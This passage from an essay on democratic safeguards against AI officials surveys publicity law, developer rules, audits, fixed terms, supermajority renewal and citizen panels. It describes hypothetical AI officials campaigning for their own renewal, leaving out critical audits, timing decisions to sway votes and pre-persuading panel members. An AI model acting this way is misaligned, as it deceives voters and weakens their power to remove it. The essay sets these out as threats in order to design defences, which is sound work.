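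Parties can also attack a government unfairly. In another case brought by the AfD, the Federal Constitutional Court held in 2018 that a government may answer criticism objectively but has no "right to counter-attack" in kind. Under this rule, an AI official could correct a false claim about the reservoir but could not add that the people making it were unfit to govern.

### American rules and who enforces them

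The Hatch Act of 1939 forbids US federal employees to use their authority "for the purpose of interfering with or affecting the result of an election" (GovInfo). The Congressional Research Service's *"Hatch Act" and Other Restrictions in Federal Law on Political Activities* notes that the act does not apply to the president or vice-president. An AI is not an employee, so a complaint would have to be against the person who set it up, and someone would have to show what that person meant the AI to do.

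A separate ban on spending fits an AI better. Since 1951, Congress has forbidden agencies to spend money on publicity or propaganda that it has not authorised. Protect Democracy's *There Are No Federal Funds for Propaganda* (2026) explains that this covers partisan material, covert messages and self-aggrandisement, such as material meant to glorify an agency or official. The ban on self-aggrandisement would help to fill the German gap, since an assistant that told everyone how well it was doing might break it without mentioning a party. The ban on covert messages is relevant to an AI that drafts letters to newspapers for grateful citizens. In 2015, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, objected to much the same practice in an environmental agency's campaign, where supporters posted a message without revealing that the agency had written it.

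Enforcement is weaker than the wording suggests. No federal agency monitors government publicity, although members of Congress can ask the GAO to investigate it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Public Relations and Propaganda*. The executive can also reject the GAO's findings. In May 2004 the GAO concluded that the health department's video news releases about Medicare were covert propaganda, but ten weeks later the Justice Department (2004) told the health department that they were not.

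More recent cases are not encouraging either. During the government shutdown that began in October 2025, many departments blamed congressional Democrats on their websites and in the automatic email replies of staff on unpaid leave. *Watchdog won’t discipline agencies over partisan shutdown posts* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that the Office of Special Counsel, which enforces the Hatch Act, took no disciplinary action but warned agencies against "derogatory" messages. MS NOW's *Trump’s partisan shutdown emails break the law, top Oversight Democrat says* reports that the Office's acting head was also the president's trade representative when a leading House Democrat asked the Office to investigate. The Office can also revise its own guidance, and in *OSC Announces Updates to Hatch Act Enforcement Rescinds past Advisory Opinions* (2025) it withdrew two opinions it had issued less than a year before.

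In November 2025, Judge Christopher Cooper ruled against the automatic emails at the Department of Education, criticising the department for turning its staff "into political spokespeople" (Connecticut Public, 2025). But the ruling relied on the employees' right not to have the government speak in their names. In a footnote, Cooper suggested that the technicians who put up the website banners would not have the same claim, because visitors were unlikely to think the banners expressed the technicians' views, according to Courthouse News. If an AI delivers a partisan message, no employee has to speak, so this protection does not apply.

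The closest parallel to an AI official comes from the Social Security Administration, which pays pensions. For more than a year it sent emails praising the Trump administration to over 70 million account holders, according to Moynihan's *The Federal Government is Emailing You Campaign Literature*. One said "America's seniors are winning!" The agency had also removed figures on its customer service from its website, so readers had less evidence to check the praise against. Recipients could compare the emails and complain about them, which would be harder with an AI assistant that could give each pensioner different praise in answer to a different question.

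### The British pre-election period

Britain relies largely on convention to limit government publicity in the weeks before a general election. Under official guidance, civil servants should avoid new announcements and publicity that could influence voters, while essential services continue and departments still answer factual enquiries. In 2024 this period lasted about six weeks.

Referendums have a stricter rule. The Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000 stops public bodies from publishing material about the question in the final 28 days. A government can act earlier, as David Cameron's did in 2016 when it sent every household a leaflet in favour of staying in the European Union. The Act also exempts material given to people who specifically asked for it. This exemption was sensible for officials answering letters, but an AI assistant mostly answers requests. It could deliver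 the government's whole case to millions of people, one question at a time, and arguably stay within the exemption.

The table applies these rules to an assistant like the water official's, supposing that it worked for a national government.

| What the assistant does | German rule | US publicity ban | UK rules before an election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why a bill has risen | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if someone asks |
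| Says the opposition would empty the reservoir | Forbidden all year | Probably forbidden | Forbidden |
| Praises itself to everyone who pays a bill | Unclear | Probably forbidden | Probably forbidden |
| Leaves out a critical audit when someone asks about prices | Hard to prove | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |

The last row matters most. It is also the hardest to enforce, because judges assess statements one at a time and a pattern of omissions shows up only across many answers. Auditors could ask a thousand questions about failures in government, then ask them again with the parties' names swapped. If the assistant mentioned known failures in 60% of its answers about the opposition but only 35% of those about the government, it would not be neutral, even if each answer seemed reasonable by itself.

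### Developers' rules on persuasion and power

The companies that build AI models have their own rules, which apply in every conversation, not just before elections. Like the German rule, these rules mainly protect voters' judgement.

Anthropic published a constitution for its general-access Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. It asks Claude to influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and never by exploiting their psychological weaknesses. On contested political questions, Claude should normally be even-handed and keep its opinions to itself, much as a civil servant would. The constitution also forbids Claude to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power. It points out that such seizures have always needed many people's cooperation, and asks Claude to refuse to cooperate, as a soldier or official might. It treats power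 as more legitimate if its holders gained it by a fair process and act openly, and if others can still check it.

That last request responds to a worry raised by Kulveit and colleagues, that automated governments will no longer need people who can refuse. But the rule on manipulation would not stop the honest persuader described earlier. Even-handedness is also only a default, and in experiments by Chen and colleagues, Claude models argued for positions they were assigned.

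OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, in October 2026. The Spec now has five values, including honesty and human agency, and its foundation is faithfulness to human intent. When a government provides the assistant, it is hard to say whose intent that is. A citizen who asks about hospital waiting times wants to know how long they are, while the ministry that pays for the assistant may want to reassure her. Honesty should prevent the assistant from giving her a false number, but it doesn't settle whether the assistant should mention that the ministry has changed how it counts waiting times.

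Each company writes its own rules, trains its models to follow them and can change the rules without asking voters. Publishing the rules helps, because outsiders can compare them with what the models do. Yet training is imperfect, and a specialised model for a government may not have the same rules as a public one. A government that dislikes a developer's limits can also look for another supplier, as the Pentagon did when it replaced Claude.

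A government could write such rules into its contract with the developer, so that the company could not change them alone. However, the government in office could then relax them. Germany's experience suggests letting opposition parties sue over a breach, and requiring more than an ordinary majority in parliament to change the rules.

### Advisers and records that the official does not control

Another approach leaves the official free to speak but makes sure that voters have other sources. This protects both what they learn and how they judge it. A resident of the dry city might ask an assistant from a different company whether the price rise was necessary. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an extract from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, imagines a personal AI that learns its owner's political preferences and advises on candidates and ballot measures. The AI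 could check its understanding by predicting how its owner would answer a new question, then asking them. The extract warns that this won't work if the AI favours the views of the company that built it, and that people who let an AI form their opinions may lose the habit of forming their own.

Learning someone's preferences also creates a problem when an official has already influenced them. If the water official has persuaded a resident that higher prices are always necessary, a faithful adviser will learn this view and recommend keeping the official. She may then take the recommendation as independent support. An adviser that sometimes gave her the best case against her view would protect her better, though she might find it more annoying.

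Rival advisers may also share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

Suppose each of three advisers misses a particular kind of misconduct 20% of the time. If their errors were independent, all three would miss it in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of cases. But a shared cause, such as a gap in the public record, might make all three miss it in 15% of cases, and adding more advisers with the same blind spot would not lower that figure. Companies can also share interests, since all of them may hope for the next government contract.

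An inspector who reads the gauge at a reservoir makes mistakes too, but probably not the same ones as a language model, which is a reason to value different kinds of sources over more AI systems. In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), Ferraz and Finan studied Brazilian towns that the federal government chose for audit by lottery. Mayors whose audits revealed corruption did worse at the next election if the results came out before it, and the effect was larger where a local radio station could spread the news. Voters needed both an outside auditor and a way to learn what it had found.

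A city could copy this by having people redo a random sample of the official's past decisions each month, working from the original evidence. The official could not know in advance which decisions they would check, so it could not behave well only on those. An independent statistics office should also decide which figures to publish, so that the official could not choose the ones voters use to judge it. Reporters would need access to the original files as well as summaries.

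These safeguards fail if the official keeps the only records, or if auditors rely on the official's tools to read them. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (Altman 2026) proposes independent audits of algorithms and AI platforms that serve the public interest. But if the government pays for those platforms and appoints their managers, they may gradually come to serve its interests instead, like the captured press in Besley and Prat's model.

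### Fixed terms

Citizens can also require an AI official's authority to expire on a fixed date unless a vote renews it. Albania's decrees on Diella stay in force until someone repeals them, so Diella stays if nobody acts. With an expiry date, those who wanted to keep an AI official would have to win a vote. This protects the last step of the loop, because a newly elected mayor would no longer have to take on a difficult and unpopular project to remove the official.

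Under Germany's *Act on the Federal Constitutional Court*, judges serve for up to twelve years and cannot be re-elected. A similar ban on renewal would remove an AI official's reason to campaign for another term, but it would also mean the official could not be punished by being denied one. A developer might still have the AI campaign for its successor. Under the Act, judges also stay in office after their terms end until their successors are appointed. This prevents gaps on the Court, but the same rule could let an AI official stay indefinitely if its replacement was never ready.

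A stricter rule would automatically cut off the AI's access on the expiry date. The rule would be credible only if the city kept another system or enough trained people ready, because no council would let the water supply fail to enforce a deadline. Keeping a replacement ready costs money every year, but it also reduces the expense and disruption of a changeover, which can make voters keep an official they think is bad.

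The official and its allies should not choose when the vote takes place. David Altman describes a November 2024 referendum in Qatar, held only weeks after the emir announced it, in which 90.6% of voters approved abolishing elections to the country's legislative council. Altman proposes a compulsory delay between a citizens' initiative qualifying for the ballot and the vote, so that people have time to hear objections. A similar delay before a renewal vote would let some of the effects of persuasion fade, but it would do little good if the official spent that time repeating its arguments.

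### A higher bar for renewal

Voters could also demand more evidence before renewing an official. In the earlier example, 30 of every 100 incumbents were good, and 30 bad ones also passed the incumbent's test because voters required only 50% confidence. If voters require 75% confidence instead, the share x of bad incumbents that pass must satisfy

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x) ≥ 0.75,

so x can be at most 1/7. Only 10 of the 70 bad incumbents now pass, and wrongful renewals fall from 30% to 10% of all cases.

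| Confidence that voters require | Good incumbents kept | Bad incumbents kept | Correct verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| 60% | 30 | 20 | 80 |
| 75% | 30 | 10 | 90 |
| 90% | 30 | 3.3 | 96.7 |

The higher bar works because it forces the incumbent to provide better information. No good incumbents lose office, since the incumbent can still design a test that every good one passes. A higher bar can do harm when the evidence is less precise. Suppose the best available test passes 27 of the 30 good incumbents and 14 of the 70 bad ones. An incumbent that passes is then about 66% likely to be good. Voters who require 50% confidence keep all 41 that pass and judge 83 of the 100 incumbents correctly, while voters who require 75% keep none and judge only 70 correctly.

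A city can't use a ballot to require that voters be 75% confident an incumbent is good. It might require 75% of the vote instead, but that is a different test. In the example, it would change nothing, because all voters have the same information and the same standard. Once they think an incumbent is 50% likely to be good, they all vote to keep it, and it wins 100% of the vote.

Requiring a higher vote share to win removes more bad incumbents when some voters are harder to convince than others. Suppose five equal groups of voters need to be 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% confident that the incumbent is good before they vote for it. To win a majority, the incumbent has to convince three groups, so it needs a test that makes voters 60% confident, and 20 bad incumbents in 100 survive. To win 75% of the vote, it has to convince four groups, which takes 70% confidence, and about 13 survive. The rule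 helps because stricter voters decide the result, so how much it helps depends on how strict they are.

An official can also exploit differences between voters. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) analyses a politician who can choose what information the public receives. Under majority rule, the politician can design this information so that different results win over different majorities, and may leave most voters worse off. Suppose a city has three equal districts and the AI official will neglect one of them, but nobody knows which. Residents will vote for renewal only if they are at least 75% confident that their own district will be served. Each district has only a two-thirds chance, so without more information everyone would vote against renewal.

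The official now runs an honest trial that reveals which district it will neglect. Residents of the other two districts know they will get good service and vote to renew, so the official wins with 67% of the vote whatever the trial reveals. Before the trial, every resident would have preferred to replace it. Requiring 75% of the vote for renewal would stop this, and Alonso and Câmara show that most voters can prefer such a rule because it makes the politician provide more useful information.

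A 75% rule would also make ordinary persuasion less effective. An official with 45% support that gained the 6 points calculated earlier would still be far short of 75%. But slightly more than a quarter of voters could remove an official, so a rival company hoping for the contract would have to persuade far fewer people than the incumbent would. Some cities might accept that risk for an official that many people already consult every day, but it is hard to justify if each replacement is expensive or the rivals are no better.

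### Randomly chosen citizens

A panel of citizens could examine the official more closely than most voters have time to. The city would choose perhaps a hundred residents by lot and pay them to spend several days hearing from auditors, engineers and people who oppose renewal. The official could submit its case in writing but could not talk to the panel in private. This protects both learning and discussion, because the panel would hear more evidence than other voters and discuss it away from the official's messages.

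Oregon has used smaller panels to review ballot measures. In 2010, 24 voters spent five days on a proposal to lengthen some prison sentences, and 21 of them opposed it. The state printed their findings in the pamphlet it sends to voters, but the measure passed with about 57% of the vote. The electorate may have had good reasons to disagree with the panel, and many people may never have read the findings. Either way, a panel that only gives advice can't be relied on to change the result.

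Giving the panel the final decision would solve that problem, but other citizens could not vote the panel out. As a compromise, the panel could call an early renewal vote or order the release of records, while all the voters would still decide whether to keep the official.

Random selection also does not remove opinions people already hold. If the official has persuaded 60% of residents, about 60 of the 100 panel members will probably arrive persuaded. The panel helps only if the evidence and discussion can change their minds. The deliberative polls in *DeliberationBench* suggest that people's views change when they question experts and each other, but none of those polls concerned an AI the participants had used for years.

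A persuasive AI official could also influence a panel indirectly. It might write the briefing papers, summarise the evidence or answer members' questions on their phones each evening. If it knew who the members were, it could start trying to persuade them weeks earlier, while renewing their permits. The city could draw the names by hand shortly before the panel meets and keep them secret. The auditors and the official's opponents could each write part of the briefing. A short, closed meeting is easier to protect than an election campaign, but the official could still influence members through neighbours it had talked to.

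### An official without a public voice

The most direct limit would be a law barring any AI that exercises public power from addressing citizens, whether through speeches, messages or conversation. This would protect voters' judgement without anyone having to decide which statements are neutral. Under such a law, Diella would lose its avatar and could not promote procurement reform, but officials could still use the platform to score tenders.

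Keeping AI officials silent has a drawback, because citizens need explanations. In the 2022 ruling, the German Court described government information as necessary as well as lawful, since people can't take part in politics without it. Someone whose application an AI has refused needs to know why in order to appeal. A silent official also couldn't correct a false accusation, so voters might remove an official who had done a good job.

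A total ban would also give up much of what makes an assistant useful. Suppose a service has 20,000 conversations a day, and a human would need ten minutes for each. Replacing the AI would take about 417 people working eight-hour shifts. But if only 5% of the conversations concern the official's own decisions or record, about 21 people could handle those, and the assistant could continue to renew permits and tell people which form they need.

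The city could separate the two jobs further by using one company's system to make decisions and another's to answer questions about services. The official that makes decisions could give its reasons in a fixed written form, and the city could publish the same text for everyone, with personal details removed. Critics could then quote the reasons, as they could quote the Sedition Act. But citizens could no longer ask the official follow-up questions, which is one of the most useful things a chatbot offers, and the written reasons could still be selective.

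A ban on speech would also leave the AI official other ways to influence voters. It could delay an unpopular price rise until after the election, or repair the pipes first in districts where the vote was close. Human officials do this too, and auditors would have to look for it in the AI's decisions. The people who speak for the official also need independence. If the 21 staff only read out answers that the AI has drafted, it is still speaking to the public through them. They would need their own access to the files, and enough knowledge of the water system to notice when a draft is wrong.
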